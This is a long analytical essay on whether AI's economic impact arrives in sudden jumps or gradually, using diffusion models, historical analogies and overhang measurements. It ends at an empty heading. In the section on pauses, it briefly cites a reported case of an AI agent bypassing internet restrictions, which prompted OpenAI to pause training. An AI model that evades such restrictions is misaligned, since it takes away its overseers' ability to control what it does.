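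Most of the delay came from the factory buildings. A steam-powered factory's engine drove its machines through heavy shafts and belts. At first, owners used electric motors to turn sections of the old shafting (group drive). The big gains came later from unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Without the shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with the machines laid out in the order that materials moved, and one department could make changes without stopping the whole plant. But this often meant building a new factory, and it didn't pay to abandon old ones that still worked, as David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. Electricity from utilities was also expensive until its real price fell substantially after 1914–17.

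For about three decades, American manufacturers' output had grown by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital they used. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and 13 of the 14 main industry groups sped up. At the old rate, the extra gain in that decade would have taken almost forty years. This was still an acceleration rather than a step, because it was spread over ten years.

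This weakens electrification as an example for the gradual view. It shows a long delay, which Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, followed by a fast and very broad rise. Obstacles smooth the overall rise only if firms get past them at different times. Factory owners had faced the same obstacles, so many of them rebuilt in the same decade, when power got cheaper and investment conditions improved.

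Historians disagree about how much of the surge to credit to electricity. David and Wright also point to the end of mass immigration, after which industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. The economist Richard Langlois thinks America's tolerance for "creative destruction" may be a better explanation than any particular technology, in a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023). If he is right, we can learn less from the 1920s about how new technologies pay off, but the slow spread of motors before then still needs an explanation.

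Cherny's own example is the tractor. He told Platformer that John Froelich invented it in Iowa in the 1890s and that tractors didn't outnumber horses in the US until the 1960s, about seventy years later. Froelich did build his machine in 1892, but histories of American farming usually give 1954 as the year tractors overtook horses, which makes the gap about sixty years.

Cherny gives three reasons why farmers were slow to adopt tractors: they needed training, early tractors often cost more than horses, and a tractor that could handle wheat might be useless for corn. Only the need for training fits the argument that users and institutions are slow. The other two were problems with the tractors themselves, which better engineering could have solved sooner. The sixty years therefore overstate how long farmers took to adopt a tractor once they could afford one that suited their crops.

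Computers were slow to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson see AI in the same position. They explain the lag with the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a technology like AI has to retrain staff and rewrite procedures, and statisticians mostly don't count that work as investment. Measured productivity therefore falls while the firm does the work and rises once the work starts to increase output.

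Imagine a firm where 100 people produce 100 units a year. For two years, ten of them work only on reorganising the firm around AI, and output falls to 90. Then they return to their normal jobs, and output rises to 120. Measured productivity first drops by 10% and then rises by a third, although the firm is only 20% more productive than when it started. If many firms did this at the same time, the statistics would show a dip and then an exaggerated jump, but if their timing varied, the dips and rises would partly cancel out.

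The J-curve also makes flat productivity hard to interpret. It could mean that AI isn't doing much, or that firms are busy reorganising in ways that will raise productivity later. The second explanation becomes less believable the longer the gains take to appear. Computers did eventually bring such gains, which DeLong's *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* dates to the late 1990s.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, made a broader version of the historical argument in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Karpathy had looked for the effects of computers and mobile phones in GDP and found only steady growth. The iPhone, for example, came out without an app store, and its effects were spread over too many years to stand out. He expected AI's effects to be spread out in the same way. Patel replied that AI able to do everything a worker does would,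 unlike earlier technologies, be labour itself. It would be like adding billions of people who could invent things, start companies and fit themselves into existing ones. He added that growth had risen before, from about 0.2% a year to 2% with the Industrial Revolution.

GDP can hide a large jump in a single industry. If an industry that makes up 1% of the economy doubled its output in a month, GDP would rise by about 1%, which is less than a normal year's growth and easy to miss during a boom or a recession. The iPhone's lack of a visible effect on GDP is therefore weak evidence against steps in particular industries. It is better evidence against a jump in the whole economy, which is what Karpathy was discussing. Patel's precedent, the Industrial Revolution, raised the growth rate over generations, so it makes a huge eventual effect more plausible without making a sudden one more likely.

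### Which speed limits the objections remove

Critics of the gradual view have several good objections, but each one weakens only some of the speed limits.

| Objection | What it weakens | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Software reaches everyone at once | Delays in distribution and in replacing equipment | Learning, workflows, organisations, law |
| People use AI without asking their employers | Organisational approval | Redesign of shared work, liability |
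| New firms build around AI from the start | Workflow redesign, organisational change | Law, and the time it takes to win customers |
| Competition punishes slow firms | Organisational reluctance | Learning, most of the law |
| AI does the integration work | Learning, workflow redesign | Approval, liability |

The comparison with factories is weakest on delivery speed, because nobody has to wait for a building to wear out before using a chatbot. The nearest equivalent to the old building is a firm's old software and badly organised records, which are usually cheaper to replace than a factory. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that removing the delay in deployment has probably made diffusion "slightly faster". They think it feels much faster because people used to have time to get ready. In the 1990s, people heard about the internet years before they could afford a connection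 at home, and many had practised at work by then. With AI, people have to decide whether to adopt a new use as soon as they hear about it, and they usually decide against it.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who co-wrote *AI 2027*, goes further in his reply for the AI Futures Project. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most conservative users, while the most aggressive ones will determine the pace of adoption. One of their examples was a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. To adopt such a tool, a hospital has to hold meetings, pay for it, connect it to its systems and train staff, whereas a doctor can get ChatGPT's opinion by typing in a question. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI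 rose from 19% to 79% in a year. He argues that language models are so general and so much like human assistants that fitting them into existing work is "near-trivial".

Alexander's 76% is hard to reconcile with the 12% of doctors who asked for a second opinion on a diagnosis. "Clinical decisions" may include much more than diagnosis, and surveys that recruit doctors in different ways can get very different answers. But even if the higher figure is right, it shows only that doctors can get around the slow process of buying software. They are still liable for their decisions, and a doctor with a chatbot can't reorganise the hospital's appointments or records on her own.

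The claim about aggressive users also depends on what we measure. These users determine when effects first appear, but a national total includes everyone. If 5% of equally sized firms double their output and the rest don't change theirs, the total rises by 5%. Alexander is less interested in such totals because his scenario depends mostly on AI companies, governments and armed forces.

New firms avoid more of the limits because they have no old workflow to redesign. The start-ups in *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* took up AI more openly than the larger firms did. Cherny described asking a couple of hundred founders at Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, whether Claude Code wrote all of their code. Half raised their hands, and only one person did when he asked whose code was entirely written by people. These founders were among the keenest users, and Cherny had made the product, but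 the contrast with a firm that needs a security review is still large.

New firms built around AI start small. If they have 1% of a market and double their share every year, they need more than five years to reach half of it. They also need the same licences as other firms, and a client who bans AI can refuse to hire them. Investors are trying to speed this up by buying ordinary businesses, such as dental practices, and rebuilding them around AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is too early to tell whether this will work.

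Competition could push older firms to adopt AI faster. Newman suggests in Second Thoughts that early adopters, such as nimble start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules as Uber ignored taxi laws, might beat their more cautious rivals. Fear of that would overcome a lot of reluctance inside older firms, but they would still have to learn how to use the tools. Competition can also make adoption jump while useful output barely rises. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in legal services, both sides of a dispute may use AI to do more work against each other, without much benefit to anyone else.

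The most serious objection is that AI could do the integration itself, as Aschenbrenner expected of his drop-in worker. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, summarises a version of this argument in which highly capable systems might even solve their own deployment problems. Past technologies couldn't do that, so people had to redesign factories around the electric motor. But an AI agent might read a firm's procedures, find the steps that no longer make sense and write new ones. If so, the record of earlier technologies and today's productivity figures would both be poor guides.

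People still do much of this work. Narayanan and Kapoor note that OpenAI has sent engineers to customers such as the farm machinery maker John Deere to help them use AI. But neither learning a firm's procedures nor connecting its software seems permanently beyond AI, so I don't expect those limits to last if models keep improving. Permission and responsibility are different because, even when an agent drafts the new procedure, a manager has to approve it and a court needs someone to hold liable.

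Newman concludes that the gradual view depends on a prediction that AI won't soon become so general and capable that it stops behaving like past technologies, and on a choice to keep people in the loop even when that is slower.

If the remaining limits are mostly rules, they may delay AI's impact without making it gradual. Suppose regulators require a doctor to approve every repeat prescription, and AI becomes able to do this safely several years before they change the rule. Clinics could install and test the software in the meantime, then all start using it on the day the rule changes.

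## When does a jump survive diffusion, and what does each view predict?

The clinics in that example all start at the same time, so the impact still arrives as a jump after the delay. For most products, the lag varies from user to user, and a simple model shows how much of the jump remains.

### A simple model of the lag

The model below is only an illustration with made-up numbers. Suppose that product k comes out at time t_k and eventually adds an amount s_k to some measure of impact. F is the share of its eventual users whose adoption lag has passed. Total impact is then:

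I(t) = sum over all products of s_k × F(t − t_k)

The simplest version of F assumes that the same fraction of the remaining users adopt the product each month:

F(t) = 1 − e^(−t ÷ T)

Here T is the mean lag. In this version the standard deviation of the lags also equals T, so a longer mean lag makes the lags more varied. Within three months of a product's launch, 63% of its effect has arrived if T is 3 months, but only 5% if T is 60 months.

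Suppose a measure stands at 100 and grows by 2% a month, and a new product will eventually add 30 to it. If the mean adoption lag is 3 months, the measure is 18% above its old trend three months after launch, which equals about eight months of normal progress. If the mean lag is 60 months, it is only 1.4% above trend at that point, or about three weeks of progress. But a product that will eventually add only 3, with a mean lag of 3 months, would put the measure 1.8% above trend after the same three months. For the first few months, a small product that people adopt quickly is therefore almost impossible to tell from a large one that they adopt slowly.

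Suppose equally important products come out every six months. Growth, meaning the impact added per month, is highest just after each release and then decays until the next one. The highest growth is e^(6 ÷ T) times the lowest.

| Mean lag | Effect within 3 months | Effect within a year | Growth just after a release ÷ growth just before the next | Share of each half-year's growth that falls in its first three months |
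|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 63% | 98% | 7.4 | 73% |
| 24 months | 12% | 39% | 1.28 | 53% |
| 60 months | 5% | 18% | 1.11 | 51% |

With the shortest lag, quarterly figures would alternate between 73% and 27% of each half-year's growth, which would be hard to miss, but with the longest they would alternate between 51% and 49%, too small a difference to detect in real data. The size of the steps also depends on the time between products. If products came out every two years, the ratio for a 24-month lag would be 2.7 instead of 1.28.

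Launches of similar size at regular intervals, like these, don't count as steps under this report's definition, because the earlier launches are part of the trend. A launch counts as a step only if it is much bigger than the ones before it or follows an unusually long gap.

An average lag can also hide a fast minority. Suppose a fifth of the impact comes from users with a mean lag of 3 months and the rest from users with a mean lag of 60. The overall mean is almost 49 months, but 17% of the effect arrives in the first three months, nearly three times as much as with a single group with that mean. This mix is probably more realistic than either extreme, and it produces a small early jump followed by a very long climb, which people on both sides could cite as evidence for their view.

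### When adoption starts slowly

In the simple model, adoption is fastest on launch day, so the line bends sharply upward there even if the lag is long. Real adoption often starts slowly because people wait to see whether a product works for others. The Bass model, which dates from 1969, allows for this. The fraction of the remaining users who adopt each month is:

p + q × F

The constant p covers people who adopt on their own, and q × F covers people who follow existing users. If q is zero, the model reduces to the simple one, with T equal to 1 ÷ p.

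Suppose p is 0.005 and q is 0.2. At launch, the product gains users at a rate of 0.5% of its eventual total per month. The rate peaks at about 5% a month a year and a half later, so the sharp bend at launch almost disappears.

Adoption can still rise in a step. If q is 1 instead of 0.2, the share of users rises from 10% to 90% in a little over four months, starting about three months after the launch. Someone who looked only at the launch month would see almost no change. Users with similar adoption thresholds could produce the same late, steep rise.

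Nobody has good values of p and q for AI as a whole. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, found only a few formal models of how AI spreads. One study they cite, of a single American higher education institution, found that AI adoption outpaced classical benchmarks by a factor of 2.34. If lags shrank by the same factor, a 60-month lag would become about 26 months, and the share of the total effect that arrives within three months of a launch would rise from 5% to 11%. Adoption can therefore be more than twice as fast as usual and still be far too slow to cause a step.

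*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (Barr, 2026) uses three successive S-curves, one for each wave of AI technology, instead of a single Bass curve. Barr, a consultant, assumes that a firm bears most of the costs in the first 12 to 18 months and that the value emerges over 24 to 42 months. This is the productivity J-curve within a single firm, and in the lag model it means that F first falls below zero. These timings are more planning assumptions than measurements, but they show the sort of lag business advisers expect.

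Products also affect one another. In Roman and Bertolotti's model, each technology grows along an S-curve towards a ceiling, and the ceiling rises as related technologies develop. A product that has stopped growing can therefore start again without a new launch, because a related technology has improved. When they add investment to the model, too much of it produces chaotic booms and busts, like those in the market for NFTs (digital certificates of ownership that people traded heavily in 2021). Before the bust, observers could easily mistake such a boom for a step.

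### When launches average out

With many products, total impact grows fairly evenly even if each one arrives with a jump, because some are always in their fast early phase and others in their slow late one. The launches don't cancel one another out, since they all push impact upward.

The economist Xavier Gabaix worked out how far this kind of averaging goes for firms and national output. In Gabaix (2011), *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, firms' growth rates vary independently, and each has the same standard deviation, σ. The standard deviation of the total's growth is then:

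σ × √(sum of squared shares)

The formula uses each firm's share of total output, but it also works with each product's share of total AI impact. For 100 equal products, the square root of the sum of squared shares is 0.10. If one product makes up half the total and 99 others divide the rest equally, it is about 0.50. So if each product's monthly growth typically varies by 20 percentage points, growth in the total varies by 2 points when the products are equal and by 10 when one makes up half the total.

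Gabaix argued that economists had relied too much on averaging. If the US had a million firms of equal size, and each firm's growth varied independently by 12% a year, together they would move GDP by only 0.012% a year, far less than the actual fluctuations of around 1%. But a few real firms are enormous, and the independent movements of the 100 largest appear to explain about a third of the variation in US output growth. Even one company can noticeably change national statistics. Nokia contributed 1.6 percentage points to Finland's growth in 2000, and a single $24 billion Microsoft dividend raised growth in Americans' personal income from 0.6% to 3.7% in December 2004. That second jump would fail the test of whether it lasts, because the dividend was a one-off payment.

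In *The role of granularity in the variance and tail probability*, Arata (2020) finds that the size of the largest firm determines both how much total output varies in response to shocks to firms and how likely extreme swings are. For AI, this means a jump is much more plausible in a market with one dominant product, such as a single kind of coding tool, than across thousands of different uses.

The formula assumes that products move independently, and AI products often don't, because many of them run on the same few models. For N equal products whose growth rates have a correlation of ρ with one another, the standard deviation of the total becomes:

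σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N)

With 100 products and a correlation of 0.3, the square root is 0.55, slightly more than when one product had half the market. A better model can improve many products in the same week, but a new product usually doesn't improve others. So a jump in a broad total is more likely to come from a new model than from a product that closes an overhang, unless that product dominates its market.

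Aschenbrenner, Narayanan and Kapoor could all accept this arithmetic, but they would still disagree about how long the lags are, how much they vary, how far apart the important releases are, and how concentrated the impact is.

### Steep but smooth growth

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a third prediction. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said he expects steep but "soft, smooth exponentials", rather than a jump or slow change. In his account, model capability grows exponentially, and diffusion into the economy follows as a second exponential, faster than for any earlier technology but still limited.

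His main evidence is Anthropic's revenue, which he says grew about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. He thought growth would slow somewhat in 2026. But he also said that large companies adopt a product like Claude Code many months later than individual developers and young start-ups, even though it is just as easy for them to install. Besides getting the usual approvals, a large company may have to justify spending $50 million and introduce the product to 3,000 developers.

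The lag model shows how Amodei's prediction can hold even if adoption is slow. Call the impact that all released products would have if everyone had adopted them the potential. If the potential grows at a constant rate r through frequent small releases, actual impact settles at:

I = potential ÷ (1 + r × T)

The lag lowers the level of impact but doesn't change its growth rate. If the potential doubles every year, impact does too. It trails the potential by about 3 months when the mean lag is 3 months, 15 months when it is 24, and 26 months when it is 60. The newest products are so much bigger than the old ones that their few early users outweigh the many people still adopting earlier products.

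This is awkward for both sides, because revenue and usage can grow fast even when adoption lags are long. But Amodei's curve depends on the potential continuing to multiply. If the potential levelled off, impact would keep rising towards it for a while, but more and more slowly.

Patel suspects that people blame slow diffusion when the models aren't good enough. He points out that companies go to great trouble to hire people and pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages. An AI should be easier to hire. It can read a firm's files and messages in minutes, it shares what other copies know, and an employer who has tested one copy has in effect tested them all. If firms still prefer to hire people, the AI probably can't do the job yet.

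Amodei agrees that today's models are not yet what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", but he thinks diffusion also slows AI's impact. The spread of Claude Code supports his view, since firms with access to the same product on the same day adopt it at different speeds. Patel's point still matters when measuring lags, because a firm that waits two years for a good enough product has no real adoption lag and might act quickly once the product improves.

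Amodei's spending decisions suggest he is unsure about the lag. He had a hunch that models as capable as the "country of geniuses" would exist within one to two years, and thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two later. He allowed for up to five years but doubted it would take that long. Anthropic has to commit to buying computing power a year or two ahead. He said it would go bankrupt if it bought enough to support $1 trillion of revenue and earned only $800 billion, so it doesn't buy as though revenue will keep growing tenfold.

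### What each view predicts

Few people predict jumps everywhere. In November 2025 the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will spread fairly gradually until someone builds "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply. They disagree about what happens after that. The *AI 2027* team expects progress to remain continuous but to accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research. At a workshop in July 2025, people from both camps spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none.

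The two camps were still developing metrics to distinguish the futures they expect. Narayanan and Kapoor also avoid detailed forecasts. They write in AI as Normal Technology that when people ask them what 2027 will look like, they answer that it will look much like 2025. Most of the table's cells are therefore inferences from each argument, not forecasts that anyone has made. The jump column follows the arguments for a sudden release of unused capability. This differs from the "qualitative jump" by 2027 that Aschenbrenner forecast in 2024, which was about what models could do.

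| Measure | Jump after a product launch | Gradual change | Steep, smooth growth | What would count against each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage, in hours | Rises within months and stays up | Sign-ups may jump, but hours climb over years | Multiplies at a steady rate | Jump: hours stay on trend after big launches. Gradual: hours double in a quarter and hold. Smooth: bursts with flat spells between them |
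| Revenue, whole industry | Moves to a higher level | Grows fast from a small base, then slows | Multiplies each year even at a very large scale | Jump: a new product only takes sales from rivals. Gradual: revenue still triples yearly at hundreds of billions of dollars. Smooth: growth fades long before that |
| Task output, such as code written | Jumps | May jump where one person can change alone | Rises steeply without a break | Jump: no break at launch. Gradual: very little. Smooth: a clear break in level |
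| Finished output, such as software released | Jumps soon after task output | Rises later and much less | Follows task output after some months | Jump: task output jumps and finished output doesn't. Gradual: both rise by similar amounts within months. Smooth: the gap widens for years |
| Firm adoption | Many firms start together | Slow S-curve, with deep use long after first use | Start-ups first, large firms some months later | Jump: a smooth curve through major launches. Gradual: most large firms reorganise within two years. Smooth: large firms stay at the trial stage for years |
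| Employment | Sudden losses or shifts in exposed jobs | Tasks change within jobs, with slow shifts between them | Exposed jobs diverge from others faster each year | Jump: no break after a launch. Gradual: a large, lasting fall within a year. Smooth: the gap stops growing while AI keeps spreading |
| Productivity | Jumps in industries that use the product | Rises over decades, perhaps after a dip | Growth speeds up year after year | Jump: no industry departs from its trend. Gradual: a broad surge within a few years. Smooth: growth stays flat as use multiplies |

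Finished output is probably the most useful row, because the three views predict sharply different things for it and the figures can be updated monthly. Task output is much less useful because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI has compressed the work of making things, so a jump in the amount of code written is hardly evidence against their view. Employment and productivity matter most to the public, but they respond slowly and many other things affect them.

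The third view has to meet a demanding standard in the revenue row. Amodei told Patel that very powerful AI might be compelling enough for revenue to grow three to ten times a year, even at hundreds of billions of dollars. His forecast is conditional on such AI arriving, so slower growth before then would weaken his general picture without refuting it.

Views differ on which firms adopt AI first. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, a draft from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, assume that a firm pays a fixed cost to adopt AI. Large firms can spread that cost over more sales, so they adopt first, and smaller firms follow as AI gets cheaper. Amodei describes start-ups adopting before large firms. Both could be right, since large firms have more to gain from adopting AI but take longer to approve it.

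A fixed cost also makes the number of adopters a poor guide to their share of the economy. Firooz and colleagues put US adoption at about 18% of firms. Suppose that firm sizes follow the pattern Gabaix describes, in which halving a size threshold doubles the number of firms above it. If a product halved the smallest size at which adoption pays, the share of firms adopting would eventually double to 36%. But the new adopters would all be smaller than the existing ones, so the share of the economy using AI would rise by much less. A survey that counts firms could therefore show a step that doesn't appear in output figures.

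Narayanan and Kapoor think that if they are wrong, they are probably entirely wrong, because their view and *AI 2027*'s rest on different accounts of cause and effect. In the joint essay, they agree that strong AGI developed and deployed within a decade would mean their view had failed or stopped being useful. A modest step in one row of the table would show only that one product met unusually few obstacles. It would take steps across several rows, especially the lower ones, to threaten their general claim.

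### How to test for a step

An analyst should choose the measure, the launch date and the size of rise that would count before looking at the data. The next task is to separate a step from an acceleration, which a simple equation can do:

ln(measure) = a + b × time + c × after + d × months since launch

"After" is 0 before the launch and 1 from then on, and "months since launch" stays at zero until the launch. The coefficient b measures the earlier trend, c measures any step, and d measures any acceleration. A c of 0.2 means an immediate rise of 22%. Leaving out the first three months after the launch allows for a step that takes a little while to complete, and a year of later data shows whether it lasts. For a percentage share, the analyst can replace the logarithm of the measure with ln(share ÷ (1 − share)), which turns a standard S-curve into a straight line.

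Noise alone will give some value for c, and placebo dates show how large a value to expect from it. The analyst pretends that the launch happened in each of, say, 40 other months, and calculates c each time. If the launch had no effect, the real date would give the largest of the 41 values only about 2% of the time. That figure is a little too low because neighbouring months share most of their data.

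The date to test for a jump has to be chosen in advance. Searching 40 months for a break, with a 5% false alarm rate for each month's test, gives about an 87% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. AI launches are so frequent that one will nearly always be close enough to a false break to look like its cause. They also leave few months without a launch to use as placebos. A second series that the product can't affect, such as the output of people who don't have access to it, is often a better comparison.

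It is harder to separate the effect of a product release from that of a model release. An overhang is easiest to detect when a new product uses a model that people already had. Putting a new model in an unchanged product measures the effect of capability instead. When both arrive on the same day, as with GPT-5, their effects can't be separated in a national total.

Staggered releases can help estimate a launch's effect. OpenAI's dots, for example, were initially missing from the Pro plan in the UK. Suppose that, in the weeks after the launch, Pro subscribers' use of agents rose by 12% in the US and 5% in the UK. The launch would then account for about 7 percentage points of the US increase, if use in the two countries would otherwise have grown at the same pace. Comparing subscribers on the same plan also holds the model fixed, as long as both countries got the same models on the same dates.

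The trend in capability may have changed too. Tillman (2026) argues that AI progress has probably sped up because developers began using much more computing power when a model answers, mainly by training it to reason at length first. An analyst who fitted a trend to the years before that change would find nearly all later results above it. The next product launch would then look like the cause of a step, even though the underlying models had been improving faster since before the launch. The analyst therefore needs to include a separate change in trend for the arrival of reasoning models, and to have enough data between that change and the product launch to tell their effects apart.

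Long lags limit what any such test can detect. A product with a 60-month lag that would eventually raise the measure by 30% had raised it only 1.4% above trend after three months. If the measure normally fluctuates by 5% from month to month, a rise that small will be undetectable whichever equation is used. Failing to detect a step therefore rules out an effect that was both large and fast, but not a large effect that arrived slowly.

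### If new models stopped

Suppose every developer stopped releasing new models for a year but kept building products around the old ones. If there is a large overhang, some of the new products should still cause jumps, until the unused capability runs out. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect impact to keep rising gradually for years, since most of the work of adoption still lies ahead. Continued growth would therefore fit both views, but its timing would differ. A pause would help distinguish them because a new model couldn't have caused a jump that followed a product launch.

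A sharp slowdown within months would count against both. It would suggest that people were already using most of what the models could do, and that better models had been driving the growth, as Patel suspects. Amodei's smooth curve would presumably bend as well, because his second exponential depends on the first.

How quickly the impact curve would bend depends on the backlog, which is the impact still to come from products already on the market. In the earlier example with equal releases every six months, the backlog averages T ÷ 6 times the full effect of one product, where T is the mean lag in months. That is half a product's worth if the mean lag is 3 months and ten products' worth if it is 60. If product releases stopped too, growth six months later would be 14% of its previous level in the first case and 90% in the second.

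The pauses of autumn 2026 are a poor substitute for this experiment. In late September OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. A pause in training mainly delays future models, and customers could keep using existing ones.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*), is closer to the experiment because it removed an actual release. But other companies kept releasing models. Anthropic launched one on 22 September (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*), and 9to5Google reported another on 30 September (*Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*). If OpenAI's usage slows this autumn, its customers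 may have moved to a rival. Industry totals would avoid that problem, but they wouldn't change much in a few weeks. With a mean lag of 24 months, even stopping every new model and product would reduce growth by only 4% after one month.

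## How much usable capability is really waiting?

Researchers have to estimate how much unused capability existing models hold, because there has been no long pause in new models that would show it. Their measurements leave little doubt that people use far less than current models can do. But none of them isolates the capability that needs only a product to become usable, and the evidence on reliability suggests that this part is much smaller than the measured gaps.

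### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote after Davos in January 2026 that "capability overhang" had kept coming up there. The same month, OpenAI published *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), which uses the term for the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. In this sense, the term covers latent capability in general, not just product overhangs.

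OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the chunks of text a model writes for itself while working through a problem. A ChatGPT Plus subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median subscriber. The heavy users used almost three times as many per message, so they presumably also sent more than twice as many messages.

Everyone in this comparison pays for the same product, so a missing product can't explain the gap. A better design might narrow it, as the GPT-5 switcher did for a while, but many light users probably have easier questions. The factor of seven also overstates how much total use could grow. If usage follows a lognormal distribution, a common pattern in which a few people use far more than everyone else, the average is about twice the median. Raising everyone below the 95th percentile to that percentile would then multiply total use by about 3.6.

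OpenAI admits that reasoning tokens are an imperfect proxy because they don't measure the most that its tools can do. It thinks the true gap is larger, since its own employees use 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical Plus subscriber, but their work suits AI unusually well. Heavy use of reasoning is also a poor guide to economic benefit. Subscribers in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use, perhaps because, as OpenAI suggests, only keen users there will pay $20 a month.

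OpenAI also gains when people use more reasoning. In another post, it equates seven times the "thinking power" with seven times the computing power, which it sells. The overhang report also promotes OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for governments. The heise online article *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that heavier use would mainly benefit OpenAI, and that the company treats people who use more reasoning as more productive.

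OpenAI's newer *Enterprise signals* reports that the top 10% of firms by AI usage generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms in June, up from 2.6 times in January. Much of that growth probably came from agents, which write far more text per job than a chatbot does, so the gap in useful work may have grown much less. Typical firms could have bought the same tools, so even if that gap did widen as fast, long and varied delays in adoption would produce this pattern without any product overhang.

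In Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory compare what language models could do at work with what people use Claude for. They take their estimate of what models could do from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which scored the tasks in O*NET, a US government database of what each occupation involves. A task scored 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do that, and 0 otherwise.

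To measure actual use, Massenkoff and McCrory count a task as covered if people use Claude for it enough at work. They give full weight to full automation and half weight to helping a person do the task. They also weight each task by the time workers spend on it. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covered only 33%.

The half weight makes this gap look bigger than it is. If people in those occupations used Claude only for assistance, 33% coverage would mean that they used it for about 66% of the tasks. The comparison also leaves out ChatGPT and every other rival. But the 94% reflects a judgement about the models of early 2023, and later ones can do more. That judgement was about speed, so a task could qualify even if a model often got it wrong.

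Massenkoff and McCrory suggest that AI may not yet be used for some tasks because they require better models, changes in the law, particular software or ways for people to check the results. Only the tasks held back by missing software would count as a product overhang, and they don't estimate what share these make up. Their example is authorising drug refills, which Eloundou's team rated as fully feasible but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude do. A better app wouldn't give Claude the authority to approve refills. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has a commercial reason to present unused capability as room for growth.

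### The same model in two harnesses

Running one model in two harnesses is a cleaner test because any large difference in the results must come from the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how few moves a model needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses.

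The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so they still fit (compaction). Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Those scores used different settings for how hard the model thinks, so the table compares the harnesses at equal settings.

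| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

At maximum reasoning effort, switching Astra from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter harness added 36 points and cut the cost by a third. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard one by 34 points.

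This comparison is strong evidence that a harness can make a very large difference, but it doesn't show that any capability was waiting for a product, because customers already had the features responsible. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the same experiment with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Retaining the model's reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, so the official test had been running the model without software that paying users already had.

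Better models mattered too. In the same Standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8%. TNW warns that a popular comparison of Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% combines the effects of the new model and the new harness.

Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. If that holds up, it would be better evidence of an overhang, because a model that seemed to fail at most of these games could already play nearly all of them. But the company tested its own product, and developers who can adjust a harness between attempts may end up fitting it to the games.

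Even a real gain on ARC-AGI-3 would be weak evidence of economic value. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Ordinary people can solve them, and ARC Prize paid its testers only about $13 per game attempted. Keeping track of earlier reasoning should also help with long office tasks, but an employer would still have to give the model the right records and permissions, and someone would have to check its work.

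### Work that fails too often

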